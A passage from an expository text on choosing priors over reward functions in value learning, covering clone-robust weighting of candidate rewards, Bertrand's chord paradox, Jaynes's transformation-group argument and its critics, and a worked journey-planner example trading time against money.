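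Merging exact copies would repair that example, but it would not make the method robust to near-copies. Halpern and colleagues discuss another voting rule with the same weakness, maximal lotteries, which chooses answers at random with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats them on average. Exact copies do not affect these lotteries, but near-copies can, however close they are.

### Weighting by the nearest region

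Procaccia and colleagues keep all the answers and weight them. They represent each possible answer as a point in a space S, for example by using a language model to turn text into a list of numbers. The weight u(x) of an answer is the fraction of S that lies closer to x than to any other answer on the list, with ties split evenly. The learner then chooses the reward function r that minimises

−Σ u(x)u(y) P(x ≻ y) log[exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))] + (η/2) Σ u(x)r(x)².

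Here P(x ≻ y) is the rate at which annotators prefer x to y, and the fraction in square brackets is the rate that r predicts. The first sum runs over pairs of answers, and η sets the strength of a penalty on large rewards. Without the weights, this is the standard method with the same kind of penalty.

In the example that illustrates the weights, S is a square with sides of length 1, and there are alternatives at three of its corners. A near-copy of the alternative at (1, 1) is then added.

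| Alternative | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The pair near the top right corner now has a combined weight of 0.42, up from 0.375. Under equal weighting, its weight would have risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if annotators' rewards change gradually across the space. Near-copies then win and lose at nearly the same rates, so it hardly matters how they divide their joint weight.

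They also tried it on descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated the annotators, whose tastes followed the same pattern as in the example with a, b and c. When they added descriptions of restaurants, which are near-copies of those about food, the standard method gave its highest reward to art instead of romance. The weighted method still gave romance the highest reward. They built the case to show the fault and draw no conclusion about how often it occurs in practice.

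Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to how uneven these weights can be. In the square, the alternative at (1, 1) loses nearly all its weight to a new alternative a short distance away. As the new alternative moves closer, the weight of (1, 1) shrinks towards zero. When the two coincide, the tie rule suddenly gives them 0.1875 each. This does little harm if the two are interchangeable. But if the distance measure misses an important difference between them, someone could place a bad candidate next to a good one and take almost all of its weight.

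In their own method, every point within a radius r of at least one candidate has one vote, split equally among all the candidates within that radius. Applied to the journey planner with r = 0.1, this gives w = 0.2 and w = 0.21 about 26% each and w = 0.8 about 49%. If r is 0.005 or less, the thrifty candidates share no votes, and each candidate gets a third. The weights also approach a third each as r grows large. Like the bandwidth in LESS, the radius determines which candidates count as copies.

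Even with an agreed measure of distance between candidates, it is unclear how near-copies should share weight. Suppose one candidate is based on time and three on money, and two of the money candidates are much closer to each other than to the third. If copies must always share the weight of a single candidate, the money group gets 1/2, with 1/4 going to the third candidate and 1/8 to each of the closer two. The third then has twice the weight of each of the others, even though all three are near-copies. If the three were evenly spaced, symmetry would give them 1/6 each, however close together they were. Berriaud and Wattenhofer use a geometric version of this case to show that a rule cannot always respect symmetry, keep a group's total fixed and give near-copies similar weights. They give up the requirement that the group's total stay strictly fixed.

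Both methods also treat equal volumes as equally important, so they apply the principle of indifference to the points of a space instead of the entries on a list. For the Paris descriptions, Procaccia and colleagues took S to be a cube with 1,500 dimensions and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points in it. They acknowledge that many of the cube's points may not correspond to any reasonable answer. Romance stayed on top when they used a region closer to the actual descriptions, but they accept that there are arguments for many choices of S. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen representation, distance and space. In the journey planner, weighting by nearest region gives the thrifty pair 50.5% of the weight if we measure lengths in w, from 0 to 1, but only 21% if we measure them in dollars per minute, from 0 to 10.

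## Why do different descriptions give different "equal" weights?

The thrifty pair's weight depended on whether we measured lengths in w or in dollars per minute. This happened because what counts as equal weighting on any continuous range depends on how we describe the range, not because of near-copies. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand set out this problem in 1889.

Bertrand's best-known example is about a chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. If a chord is drawn at random, how probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle? In a circle of radius 1, each side of the triangle passes 1/2 from the centre, and the chord is longer if it passes closer than that. In *Bertrand's Geometrical Paradoxes*, Norton derives each of Bertrand's three answers from the principle of indifference.

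If one end of the chord is at a corner of the triangle, the chord can make any angle from 0 to 180 degrees with the tangent, the line that just touches the circle there. The two sides of the triangle that meet at that corner are at 60 and 120 degrees, and any chord between them is longer than a side. If all angles are equally probable, the probability of a chord longer than a side is 1/3.

We could fix the direction of the chord instead. Its distance from the centre can then be anything from 0 to 1, and the chord is long if this distance is below 1/2. If all distances are equally likely, the probability of a long chord is 1/2.

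Or we could identify each chord by its midpoint. Every point inside the circle except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The long chords have their midpoints in an inner disc of radius 1/2, which covers a quarter of the area. If equal areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.

In all three calculations, a chord is long if its distance d from the centre is below 1/2. But the first spreads probability evenly over an angle, the second over d, and the third over area, which grows with d².

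All three answers are consistent with the symmetry of the circle, so that symmetry can't decide between them. A rotation only turns a chord into another chord of the same length, so each length has its own orbit, and symmetry doesn't determine the orbits' weights, just as it didn't for the wishes about train seats. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference if the principle requires only this rotational symmetry. For example, the answer is 0.9 if all directions are equally probable and distances below 1/2 have a total probability of 0.9.

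### Why a flat density does not stay flat

When probability is spread smoothly over a continuous quantity, each exact value has probability zero, so we assign probabilities to intervals. A density is probability per unit of the quantity. If x has density p(x), a short interval of length Δx around x has probability of about p(x)Δx. A uniform distribution has a constant density, so intervals of equal length have equal probability.

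Now describe the same cases by another quantity y, which always rises or always falls as x rises. The interval of length Δx becomes one of length Δy. Both contain the same cases, so they must have the same probability, and as the intervals shrink we get the change-of-variables formula:

p(y) = p(x) |dx/dy|.

If the density of x is flat, the density of y is flat only if dx/dy is constant, so that the graph of y against x is a straight line. Changing dollars to cents, or w to 1 − w, therefore keeps the density flat. Squaring a quantity or taking its reciprocal stretches some intervals more than others, and the density ends up lower where the stretching is greater.

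Van Fraassen gives a simple case in *Indifference*. A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm. If edge length is uniformly distributed, the probability is 1/2. But we can also describe the cubes by face area, which is at most 4 square cm, or by volume, which is at most 8 cubic cm. A cube with an edge of at most 1 cm has a face area of at most 1 square cm and a volume of at most 1 cubic cm, so the probability is 1/4 if area is uniform and 1/8 if volume is uniform.

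In van Fraassen's version of a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises, a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least half of it is water. If the proportion of water is uniform between 1/10 and 9/10, the answer is 1/2. The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/9 and 9, and at least half the glass is water when this ratio is at most 1. If this ratio is uniform, the answer is (1 − 1/9)/(9 − 1/9), or 0.1. If its reciprocal, the ratio of water to wine, is uniform instead, the answer is 0.9.

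Norton argues in *Problems for Probability* that we can't always avoid these conflicts by dividing the possibilities as finely as possible and weighting the smallest pieces equally. With two tossed coins, that would mean counting heads-tails and tails-heads separately, but a continuous range has no smallest pieces. He also shows that a similar conflict can arise with only 13 possibilities. Suppose someone has chosen a square, we don't know how, from a diamond-shaped board whose rows have 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares, as do its columns. If the five rows are equally probable, the single squares at the top and bottom each have a probability of 1/5. Both are in the middle column, so that column must have a probability of at least 2/5. But if the columns are equally probable, it has only 1/5. Weighting the 13 squares equally would be consistent, but it would make neither the rows nor the columns equally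 probable.

### What is a minute worth?

The journey planner has the wine and water problem, with time and money as the two ingredients. So far we have described its candidates by w, the share of the reward that depends on time. We could equally use the ratio

r = w/(1 − w),

which is the number of dollars that a minute is worth to the person. Its reciprocal, 1/r, is the number of minutes that a dollar is worth. Suppose the person once paid an extra $5 to save 15 minutes, and once refused to pay an extra $30 to save 10. If they never choose wrongly, r is between 1/3 and 3, so 1/r is also between 1/3 and 3, and w is between 1/4 and 3/4. These values make up the feasible set.

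How probable is it that a minute is worth at most $2 to this person? The condition r ≤ 2 is the same as 1/r ≥ 1/2, and the same as w ≤ 2/3. The answer depends on which quantity is uniform:

- if r is uniform, (2 − 1/3)/(3 − 1/3) = 0.625;
- if w is uniform, (2/3 − 1/4)/(3/4 − 1/4) = 0.833;
- if 1/r is uniform, (3 − 1/2)/(3 − 1/3) = 0.9375.

The change-of-variables formula explains the extra probability. If w is uniform, its density is 2, and since dw/dr = 1/(1 + r)², the density of r is 2/(1 + r)². This falls from 1.125 at r = 1/3 to 0.125 at r = 3. So an assistant that weights all values of w equally gives a narrow range of r near 33 cents a minute about nine times the probability of an equally wide range near $3. If it weights all values of 1/r equally instead, the factor is 81.

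These differences can change whether the assistant books a taxi. If the reward of a journey stays wT + (1 − w)M for every candidate, only the probabilities vary, and the assistant needs only the average of w. This is 0.5 if w is uniform. If r is uniform between 1/3 and 3, it is the average of r/(1 + r), which is 1 − (3/8) ln 3, or about 0.588. If 1/r is uniform, it is about 0.412. A taxi that saves 10 minutes for an extra $12 is worth booking if the average of 10w is more than the average of 12(1 − w), which requires an average w above 0.545. The assistant therefore books it only if r is uniform. If the taxi costs an extra $8, the average must be above 0.444, so the assistant books it if either w or r is uniform, but not if 1/r is.

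| Uniform quantity | Probability that r ≤ 2 | Average w | Taxi for $12 | Taxi for $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, dollars per minute | 0.625 | 0.588 | books | books |
| w, share of time | 0.833 | 0.500 | declines | books |
| 1/r, minutes per dollar | 0.9375 | 0.412 | declines | declines |

A programmer may make this choice without noticing, because many programs replace a continuous range with a finite list of equally weighted values. Five values of w, evenly spaced from 1/4 to 3/4, include two at which a minute is worth more than a dollar. Five values of r, evenly spaced from 1/3 to 3, include three such values. Neither list contains near-copies when distance is measured in its own variable. The problem also appears when a learner moves from rewards to behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that a commonly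 used uniform prior over rewards gives different policies different weights.

Exchanging minutes and dollars turns r into 1/r and w into 1 − w. If the assistant's information really is the same after the exchange, two of the three priors are ruled out, uniform r and uniform 1/r, because the exchange turns each into the other. A uniform w is still allowed, but so are infinitely many other priors, including the one that is uniform in the logarithm of r. The only constraint on the probability of r > 2 is that it must equal the probability of r < 1/2, so neither can be above 1/2. The probability that r is at most 2 can therefore be anything from 1/2 to 1.

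### What "ill-posed" means

Bertrand concluded that none of his three answers was right or wrong, because the question was "badly posed". Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it requires a unique solution but doesn't have one. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that a problem can be ill-posed in two ways, with very different consequences for the principle.

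A problem can be clearly defined and still lack a unique solution. For example, infinitely many pairs of numbers x and y satisfy both x + y = 2 and 2x + 2y = 4. A question can also be ambiguous about which problem we are meant to solve. Someone who asks "How do I get to the bank?" could mean a river bank or a bank with money in it, and we can resolve the ambiguity by asking which they meant.

The principle of indifference is supposed to give an answer whenever we have no reason to distinguish the possibilities, so it fails if Bertrand's question is definite and has no unique answer. According to Shackel, a defender has two options. The Distinction strategy is to show that the question is really several questions, each with its own answer. The Well-posing strategy is to show that it is one question with one right answer, which we can find using some further principle.

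### Is it several questions?

The philosopher Louis Marinoff took the first option in 1994. He distinguished seven procedures for producing a random chord and allowed that there might be infinitely many. Each procedure gives a definite probability, so the answers no longer contradict one another. Burock takes a similar view of von Mises's puzzle in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox* (2005), arguing that a probability has meaning only within the set of possibilities it belongs to.

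Van Fraassen objects that this gives up the principle it is meant to save. The principle was supposed to turn an incomplete description into a definite problem. If someone first has to tell us which quantity is uniform, we no longer need the principle. Shackel adds that we can ask about random choice in general, just as we can ask the way to the riverside when several routes lead there. Not knowing which procedure produced the chord is just more ignorance, which the principle is supposed to handle.

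Being indifferent between the procedures too, and averaging their answers, doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which descriptions we list, just as equal weights depend on which candidates we list. For the three ways of drawing a chord, the average is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3, or 13/36. For the assistant's three priors, the average probability that r is at most 2 is about 0.80, but adding a fourth prior, uniform in r², which gives 0.4375, lowers the average to 0.71. Shackel argues that averaging over every possible distribution doesn't help either, because there are many ways to spread weight over the distributions and no natural one to call uniform.

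In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) answers that last point, defending a solution he proposed with Diederik Aerts in 2014. He splits Bertrand's question into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to say what we are throwing at the circle. A long stick gives a probability of 1/2, two pebbles that land on the circumference give 1/3, and one pebble that lands inside and marks the chord's midpoint gives 1/4. The hard problem is to say what "at random" means when we know what is being thrown but not how. He addresses it by averaging over all the ways of throwing the object.

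Sassoli de Bianchi proves that the average doesn't depend on most details of the weights on the ways of throwing. If we cut the range of possible positions into pieces of equal length, and the weights stay the same however we rearrange the pieces, the average is always the uniform distribution. But we have to know which pieces are equal in length. He also proves that no distribution stays the same both under these rearrangements and under transformations that stretch some pieces and shrink others, so he concedes to Shackel that averaging cannot supply a notion of size. For the assistant, averaging gives 0.833 if we cut the range of w into equal pieces and 0.625 if we cut the range of r into equal pieces.

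On his view, the object we throw supplies the notion of size. For a stick that lands on a floor, the natural notion is the only way of measuring sets of lines, apart from the choice of unit, that stays the same when we move or turn the floor. A person's trade-off between time and money has no obvious counterpart to the stick. The nearest thing might be a fact about where the person came from. If the assistant knew that this user was drawn at random from a population in which five sixths of people have r at most 2, the probability that r is at most 2 would be 0.833 whether it worked with w, r or 1/r, because the change-of-variables formula would carry the same distribution from one description to the next. Changing the description causes trouble only when we also assume that the new quantity is uniform, and facts about the population would give us no reason to assume that.

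### Is there one right answer?

The Well-posing strategy requires a reason to prefer one description to the others. *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (Shackel, 2024) examines manuscripts in which the philosopher Franz Brentano offered one for chords. Brentano argued for a probability of 1/4 because nearly every point in the circle is the midpoint of exactly one chord, so we can count chords by counting points. But a one-to-one match doesn't preserve size. For example, every value of w matches exactly one value of r, but equal stretches of w match unequal stretches of r.

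Shackel goes further and rules out 1/4 altogether. All the diameters have the same midpoint, the centre, so the method that gives 1/4 assigns the whole set of diameters a probability of zero, though there are infinitely many of them. This objection seems to rule out the other two methods as well. If the distance from the centre is uniform, the probability that it is exactly zero is zero, and if the angle is uniform, so is the probability that it is exactly 90 degrees, so these methods also give the diameters no probability.

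In his more famous attempt, Jaynes uses symmetry to argue for 1/2, since the question mentions neither the size nor the position of the circle. Shackel grants that the Well-posing strategy may be impossible to refute conclusively, because someone might always find a new principle. In 2007 he saw no reason to expect one, and concluded that the paradox still refuted the general principle of indifference. His later book, *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference* (2024), proposes a solution that restricts when indifference applies, using a more general principle about evidence. Such a restriction could remove the contradiction without giving the assistant a probability for r ≤ 2, and the assistant would still have to decide whether to book the taxi.

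## Did Jaynes show that symmetry selects one answer?

Rotational symmetry does not rule out any of the answers to Bertrand's question. Jaynes (1973) argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* that the question has two further symmetries, and that these leave only the answer 1/2. Of the ten earlier writers he quotes, only Émile Borel had preferred one of Bertrand's answers. Borel also chose 1/2, but gave no proof.

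The argument starts from the consistency rule that if we have the same state of knowledge in two problems, we must assign the same probabilities in both. We apply it by looking for what a question leaves out. Bertrand's question doesn't mention which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or where it lies. Someone who considers a larger circle in another place therefore has the same information as we do and must assign the same probabilities.

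Jaynes calls this indifference between problems. He thinks intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally possible, but anyone can check what a question leaves out. For example, a question about poker hands doesn't specify the order of the deck before the shuffle, so the answer must stay the same under all 52! reorderings of the cards, which gives the usual probabilities. Most omissions are useless, though. Bertrand's question also doesn't specify the time of day or the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay, but nobody thought these mattered.

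He attaches a condition to all of this: the answer must have these invariances if the question has a definite answer at all.

### From three symmetries to one half

Jaynes imagines tossing long straws onto a circle of radius R. Each straw that crosses the circle makes a chord, which we can describe by its midpoint, at distance r from the centre in direction θ. We want f(r, θ), the probability density of the midpoint per unit of area.

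We apply each symmetry in two steps. First, without assuming any symmetry, we work out how two observers' densities must be related if they are describing the same straws. Then we assume that the observers have the same state of knowledge, so they must use the same density function.

A second observer looks from a direction rotated by an angle α and uses a density g. Both observers describe the same straws, so f(r, θ) = g(r, θ − α). They also know the same things, so f and g are the same function. Then f(r, θ) = f(r, θ − α) for every α, so f can't depend on θ, and we can write it as f(r).

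**Scale.** A second observer considers a smaller circle with the same centre and radius aR, where a is at most 1. A straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one, and its chords in the two circles have the same midpoint. The density for the small circle, h, is therefore f adjusted to count only the straws that reach the small circle:

h(r) = f(r) / (2π ∫ f(u)u du),

where the integral runs from 0 to aR. But the small problem is also a scaled-down copy of the large one, so a²h(ar) = f(r). Combining the two equations gives

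a²f(ar) = 2πf(r) ∫ f(u)u du.

If we differentiate this with respect to a, set a = 1 and solve the resulting equation, we get

f(r) = qr^(q−2) / (2πR^q),

where q can be any positive number.

Under this formula, the midpoint lies within a distance s of the centre with probability (s/R)^q, so a chord is long with probability (1/2)^q. Bertrand's answer of 1/2 corresponds to q = 1, and his answer of 1/4 to q = 2. The method that makes angles uniform gives 1/3 and doesn't fit the formula for any q. If it is right for one circle, then among the chords that also cross a concentric circle half as wide, 48% are long by the smaller circle's standard, instead of a third. The method could therefore be right for at most one size of circle.

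**Translation.** A second observer considers a circle of the same size whose centre is a distance b away. A straw that crosses both circles has a different midpoint in each. If we measure θ from the direction of the shift, the midpoint at distance r from the first centre becomes one at distance |r − b cos θ| from the second. Take any small region Γ of midpoints in the first circle, and let Γ′ be the region that the same straws produce in the second. Both regions must have the same probability, because a midpoint in Γ and a midpoint in Γ′ are one event. With the formula for f, this means that

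∫ r^(q−1) dr dθ = ∫ |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) dr dθ,

where both integrals run over Γ. They can agree for every Γ only if q = 1. The density is then 1/(2πRr), which makes the distance from the centre uniform, and a chord is long with probability 1/2.

The choice q = 2 also fails, because the share of long chords then depends on where the circle is. Suppose straws fall so that their midpoints spread evenly over the area of one circle, and the same pattern continues outside it. Then 25% of the chords on that circle are long, compared with about 44% on a circle of the same size centred on the first one's edge.

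The translation requirement alone fixes the answer, so the scale requirement serves as a check. If the two had conflicted, Jaynes would have concluded that the question has no answer. Henri Poincaré had already shown that only one density for lines in a plane stays the same when we shift and rotate the plane. Later writers ignored this, Jaynes thinks, because they saw no reason for random lines to have that property. He tried to supply a reason based on what the question leaves unspecified.

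### Straws on a floor

Jaynes also tested the result with Charles Tyler. They stood and tossed broom straws at a 5-inch-wide circle on the floor until 128 straws had crossed it. They sorted the chord lengths into ten groups and found a very close match with the predicted distribution. The sample was large enough to separate Bertrand's three answers, which predict about 64, 43 and 32 long chords out of 128, because chance would typically shift these numbers by only 5 or 6.

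Jaynes uses what the question leaves out to predict how tossed straws will fall, but he accepts that ignorance can't do this by itself, since having no reason to prefer one event over another "is not enough to make them ...". A precise machine could toss straws to produce any distribution on a given circle.

Jaynes gets from what we know to the frequencies we should expect by arguing that the thrower lacks the skill to produce any others. By his derivation, any rain of straws that departs from his prediction must give different distributions on different circles. Someone who can't even be sure of hitting a 5-inch circle surely can't consistently produce one distribution on that circle and another on a circle a few inches away. So we should expect the invariant distribution whenever the region where the straws might land is large compared with the circle. Similarly, if poker hands don't come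 up at the usual rates, the rates must depend on the deck's original order, which means someone hasn't shuffled properly.

Jaynes had no general proof that his method predicts frequencies, only about a dozen problems in which he had found no counterexample. His argument also needs a premise about how widely the tosses scatter, which Bertrand's question doesn't include.

### Other ways to make a chord

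Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, re-examines the translation step. When the observer turns, a chord's midpoint is the same point, described differently. When the circle moves, the midpoint becomes a different point, and its location depends on how the chord was made. With a tossed straw, the line stays fixed and the midpoint changes. Drory describes another procedure in which the midpoint stays fixed and the line changes.

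Fix each straw to a dart so that it can swivel, and throw the dart at the circle. The point where it lands becomes the midpoint of the chord, and we turn the straw until the dart is halfway along it. (Drory excludes diameters, which all share a midpoint. He notes that Bertrand himself asked how probable it is that a chord is shorter than the side, and no diameter is.) Now shift the circle by b. The dart is at a new distance from the centre,

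r′ = √(r² + b² − 2rb cos θ),

and the straw has to turn to a new angle. Rotation and scale still give the formula with q. But both observers are now considering the same points on the same patch of floor, so translation requires f(r) = f(r′). The density must be equal at all distances, which makes q = 2, and a chord is long with probability 1/4.

To get 1/3, someone stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle and walks in the direction it points until they reach the edge. There they spin it again and draw a line in the new direction, extended both ways so that it must cross the circle. Call the two angles α and β. Changing the circle's size changes neither angle, so scale invariance requires nothing. Translation requires nothing either. The circle can be anywhere, but the person has to know where its centre is before the first spin. Rotation does all the work. The question doesn't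 specify which way the person faces at either spin, and we can choose the zero of each angle separately, so

f(α, β) = f(α − θ, β − φ)

for every θ and φ. Only a constant density satisfies this, and it gives 1/3.

Drory's fourth procedure marks the chord directly, as a straw does. This answers the objection that the earlier procedures look artificial because they select points and then add a chord. Someone chooses a point on the circumference, balances a pointed stick upright on it and lets go. If the stick is at least as long as the circle's diameter and falls across the circle, it marks a chord.

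Two circles can share such a stick only if the point of release lies on both circumferences. So the only translations to consider are those that keep this point on the circumference, and each has the same effect as rotating the circle about that point. The angle at which the stick falls must then be uniformly distributed, and the answer is again 1/3.

| Procedure | Rotation requires | Scale requires | Translation requires | Answer |
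|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossed straw | no dependence on direction | the formula with q | q = 1 | 1/2 |
| Straw on a dart | no dependence on direction | the formula with q | q = 2 | 1/4 |
| Two spins of a needle | both angles uniform | nothing | nothing | 1/3 |
| Stick released at the edge | no dependence on the starting point | nothing | angle of fall uniform | 1/3 |

He tried the last procedure with a circle drawn on paper. He dropped the paper with a twist, twirled a pencil inside the circle to pick a point on the edge, and released the stick there. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords (33.9%) were long. A true rate of 1/2 would give about 181 long chords and a rate of 1/4 about 91, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 123 and either number.

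So an experiment supports 1/3 just as the broom straws support 1/2. Drory concludes that Jaynes had the logical order backwards. Jaynes's analysis was a mathematical description of tossing straws, so the straws did not independently confirm it. The philosopher Donald Gillies imagined a scientist who starts with the answer 1/4, finds that tossed straws refute it, and then discovers the invariance argument. Drory replies that the scientist might equally have tried another procedure and found that it confirmed 1/4.

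### What Jaynes can reply

A defender of Jaynes can point out that tossing straws is the only method we can carry out without knowing where the circle is. The needle starts at the circle's centre, and the stick stands on the circle's edge. A dart can land anywhere, but someone then has to turn the straw to suit the circle. If a random chord means one that comes from a line chosen without regard to the circle, the answer is 1/2.

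Sassoli de Bianchi supports this reply with the measure on lines that stays the same when we move or turn the floor. This measure gives a reason to weight equal distances equally, so doing so is more than an arbitrary choice of description. But he also finds an invariant measure when two pebbles land on the rim, and when one lands inside the circle. He considers it "largely a matter of taste" whether we then call the paradox solved or the question incomplete.

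*Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) also obtains 1/2 for a tossed stick, by averaging over ways of tossing it, but maintains that any solution must first specify what we are throwing. This concedes Drory's main point. Bertrand asked for a random chord of a circle and did not specify that it must come from a line chosen without regard to the circle.

The defender can also point out that Jaynes claimed only that the answer must be invariant if there is a definite answer. Drory's derivations don't contradict this, but they suggest that the question has no definite answer. The question mentions neither straws nor falling sticks, so someone who thinks of one and someone who thinks of the other have received the same question. By the rule of consistency, they should assign the same probabilities, but no distribution meets the requirements of both.

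Jaynes considered that verdict for the puzzle about wine and water. His version asks for the probability that a mixture is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. He could not see how to apply his method to this puzzle without ambiguity, and suggested that it leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the resulting invariances. He also proposed presuming that a problem has a definite answer until someone proves otherwise. Drory's derivations come close to proving that the chord problem has no definite answer.

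Jaynes's method still has a more modest use, which Drory recommends. Someone who tosses a straw doesn't choose its midpoint, so even if we know the procedure, it isn't obvious which quantity should be uniform. We can work that out from the procedure's symmetries, and we can trust the result because it depends on the physical details of the toss.

### Which question did he answer?

Shackel had objected to the translation step in 2007. To compare two circles, Jaynes treats a chord in one and the chord on the same line in the other as a single event. This makes sense for straws, but Bertrand's question is about any circle, and nothing in it links a chord picked in one circle to a chord in another. In Shackel's view, Jaynes solved a restricted version of the problem, in which we select chords using infinite lines in the plane.

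Shackel also points out that Jaynes warns against indifference between events but ends up giving two regions equal probability. A good reply is that the regions get equal probability because the same straws produce them, which doesn't require indifference between different events. This reply doesn't help with the first objection, though, because the chords are a single event only if a single line makes both.

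Shackel regards 1/2 as exact for straws of any length, while Drory thinks it strictly holds only for infinitely long ones. Drory seems right if a toss counts only when the straw crosses the whole circle, because a straw is more likely to span a short chord than a long one. If the straws are four times as long as the circle is wide, and their centres and directions are uniform, about 47% of the chords are long. Bertrand never mentioned the straw's length, and *Bertrand's paradox, principle of indifference and frequencies* removes the dependence on it by letting the length go to infinity.

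Marinoff held that Bertrand's question is several questions, and that Jaynes was only arguing about which of them represents it best. One of Marinoff's procedures resembles tossing straws. As Shackel reconstructs it, we take a point outside the circle and draw a line through it, with all directions that meet the circle equally probable. About a third of the chords are long if the point is almost on the circumference, 48% if it is two radii from the centre, and 49.7% if it is five radii from the centre. Marinoff took the limit as the distance grows, which is 1/2. Shackel objects that this leaves out the straws whose centres land inside the circle.

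These figures are still useful to a defender of Jaynes. All the lines pass through one point, so the procedure isn't invariant under translation, yet it gives nearly 1/2 once the point is a few radii away. This fits the argument about skill, since the details of the procedure matter little if it operates on a much larger scale than the circle. The falling stick is different because it starts on the circumference, however small the circle is.

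Shackel wants to restrict the principle of indifference, not abandon it. In his article on Brentano he calls it a necessary truth, since it would make no sense to have equal reason to expect any card from a shuffled pack and yet give two cards different probabilities. The restriction he proposes in his 2024 book doesn't rely on symmetry, and the book's chapter on symmetry is subtitled "The Forlorn Hope". In *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom (2020) argue that Jaynes's other main rule for choosing probabilities, which selects the most spread-out distribution the known facts allow, does no better with the chords.

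The best argument against a restriction is that people often need probabilities in cases where it would leave them with none. Jaynes points to James Clerk Maxwell, who predicted the viscosity of gases by reasoning about which arrangements of molecules were equally possible. The prediction seemed to conflict with common sense, but experiments later confirmed it. This was an impressive success, though the experiments were needed to show that gases behave as the symmetry requires.

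### When a new description brings a new symmetry

Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, treat the paradox as a fact about groups and their measures. A suitable group of transformations has a Haar measure, the only measure, apart from a constant factor, that the group leaves unchanged. This measure is length for shifts along a line and angle for rotations of a circle. On their reading, the principle of indifference assigns probabilities by the Haar measure of whatever space we use to label the outcomes.

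"Defusing Bertrand's Paradox", by Zalán Gyenis and Miklós Rédei, defines labelling invariance as getting the same probabilities when we relabel the same outcomes with another space that has a Haar measure and use that measure instead. The paper shows that labelling invariance fails in general, and interprets Bertrand's paradox as the proof. The philosopher Sorin Bangu had tried to block the paradox by allowing only new labels that preserve randomness, but the paper shows that this works only in trivial cases.

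They don't think the failure defeats the principle of indifference, because relabeling alone doesn't change the probability of any event. As with w and r in the journey planner, the probability changes only if we also assign a uniform distribution to the new quantity.

Jaynes could accept nearly all of this. His rule requires us to assign the same probabilities in two problems only if we know the same things in both, and it doesn't require every description to have the same uniform distribution. But if each description can have its own group, we need a way to decide which group is relevant, and Drory's examples suggest that for chords this depends on the procedure. Gyenis and Rédei also argue that no version of the principle can guarantee accurate descriptions or successful predictions. Jaynes agreed that ignorance alone couldn't guarantee them, so he needed the argument about skill.

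### What would correspond to the unskilled tosser?

A value learner could apply that argument to reward functions only if some process produced them as blindly as an unskilled person tosses straws. That process could be how people come to want what they want, or how someone came up with the list of candidates. Either way, the invariance is a claim about the process and could be false.

Suppose the assistant treats minutes and dollars as interchangeable, so that r and 1/r have the same distribution. If this described real people, half of them would value a minute at more than a dollar, or $60 an hour. The same argument with money counted in cents implies that half of them would value a minute at more than a cent, or 60 cents an hour. Both can be true only if nobody values their time between 60 cents and $60 an hour.

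The processes that shape people's values are, in Jaynes's terms, like a skilled tosser who keeps aiming at the same part of the floor. For example, how much a minute is worth to someone depends on their wages, their rent and how soon they have to collect their children, and these tend to put it in a particular range.

Part of the argument about skill does carry over. Jaynes needed the straws to scatter widely compared with the circle, and the counterpart is a population whose values vary widely and smoothly compared with the feasible set. Suppose the person's choices have narrowed r to between 0.9 and 1.1. The probability that r is at most 1 is then 0.50 if r is uniform, 0.525 if w is uniform and 0.55 if 1/r is uniform. The choice of description makes little difference because any smooth distribution is nearly flat over so short a range. When the feasible set ran from 1/3 to 3, the probability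 that r was at most 2 ranged from 0.625 to 0.94, depending on the description.

But smoothness is also an assumption about people. If many travellers settle on a round figure of a dollar a minute, the true distribution has a spike at r = 1, inside the narrow range, and all three calculations could be badly wrong.

Jaynes also requires the statement of a problem to include anything that common sense tells us may influence the result, and if we leave something out, the failure is ours. For journeys, this would include incomes and fares, which make minutes and dollars no longer interchangeable. A defender might argue that Jaynes's rule is about knowledge, so an assistant that knows nothing about people can apply it without predicting how many of them value their time highly. But if the assistant really has no relevant information, its problem is more like the wine and water problem than the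 straws problem, because it doesn't know of any procedure that produced the ratio.

A blind process may be easier to find behind the list of candidates. Suppose an engineer wrote a program that draws values of w between 0 and 1, with all values equally probable. From this procedure, we can work out how often each kind of reward function will appear on the list. But Jaynes's straw tosses produced the chords he wanted to predict, whereas the program produces the candidates and had no part in forming the person's values. Even if half of the candidates are thrifty, we can't infer how many people are, unless the engineer had evidence that people's values follow the same distribution.

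## Which symmetries do reward functions have, and which priors do they allow?

Jaynes's method requires a transformation that leaves our information unchanged. Reward functions have many of these, but most only redescribe the same preference. To support equal weights for rival candidates, such a transformation has to turn one preference into a different one.

### Many descriptions of one preference

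Doubling the reward of every journey doesn't change which journey the person prefers, and neither does adding 5 to each. When rewards arrive over several steps, a less obvious change has the same effect. It is called potential shaping. We give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward function R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

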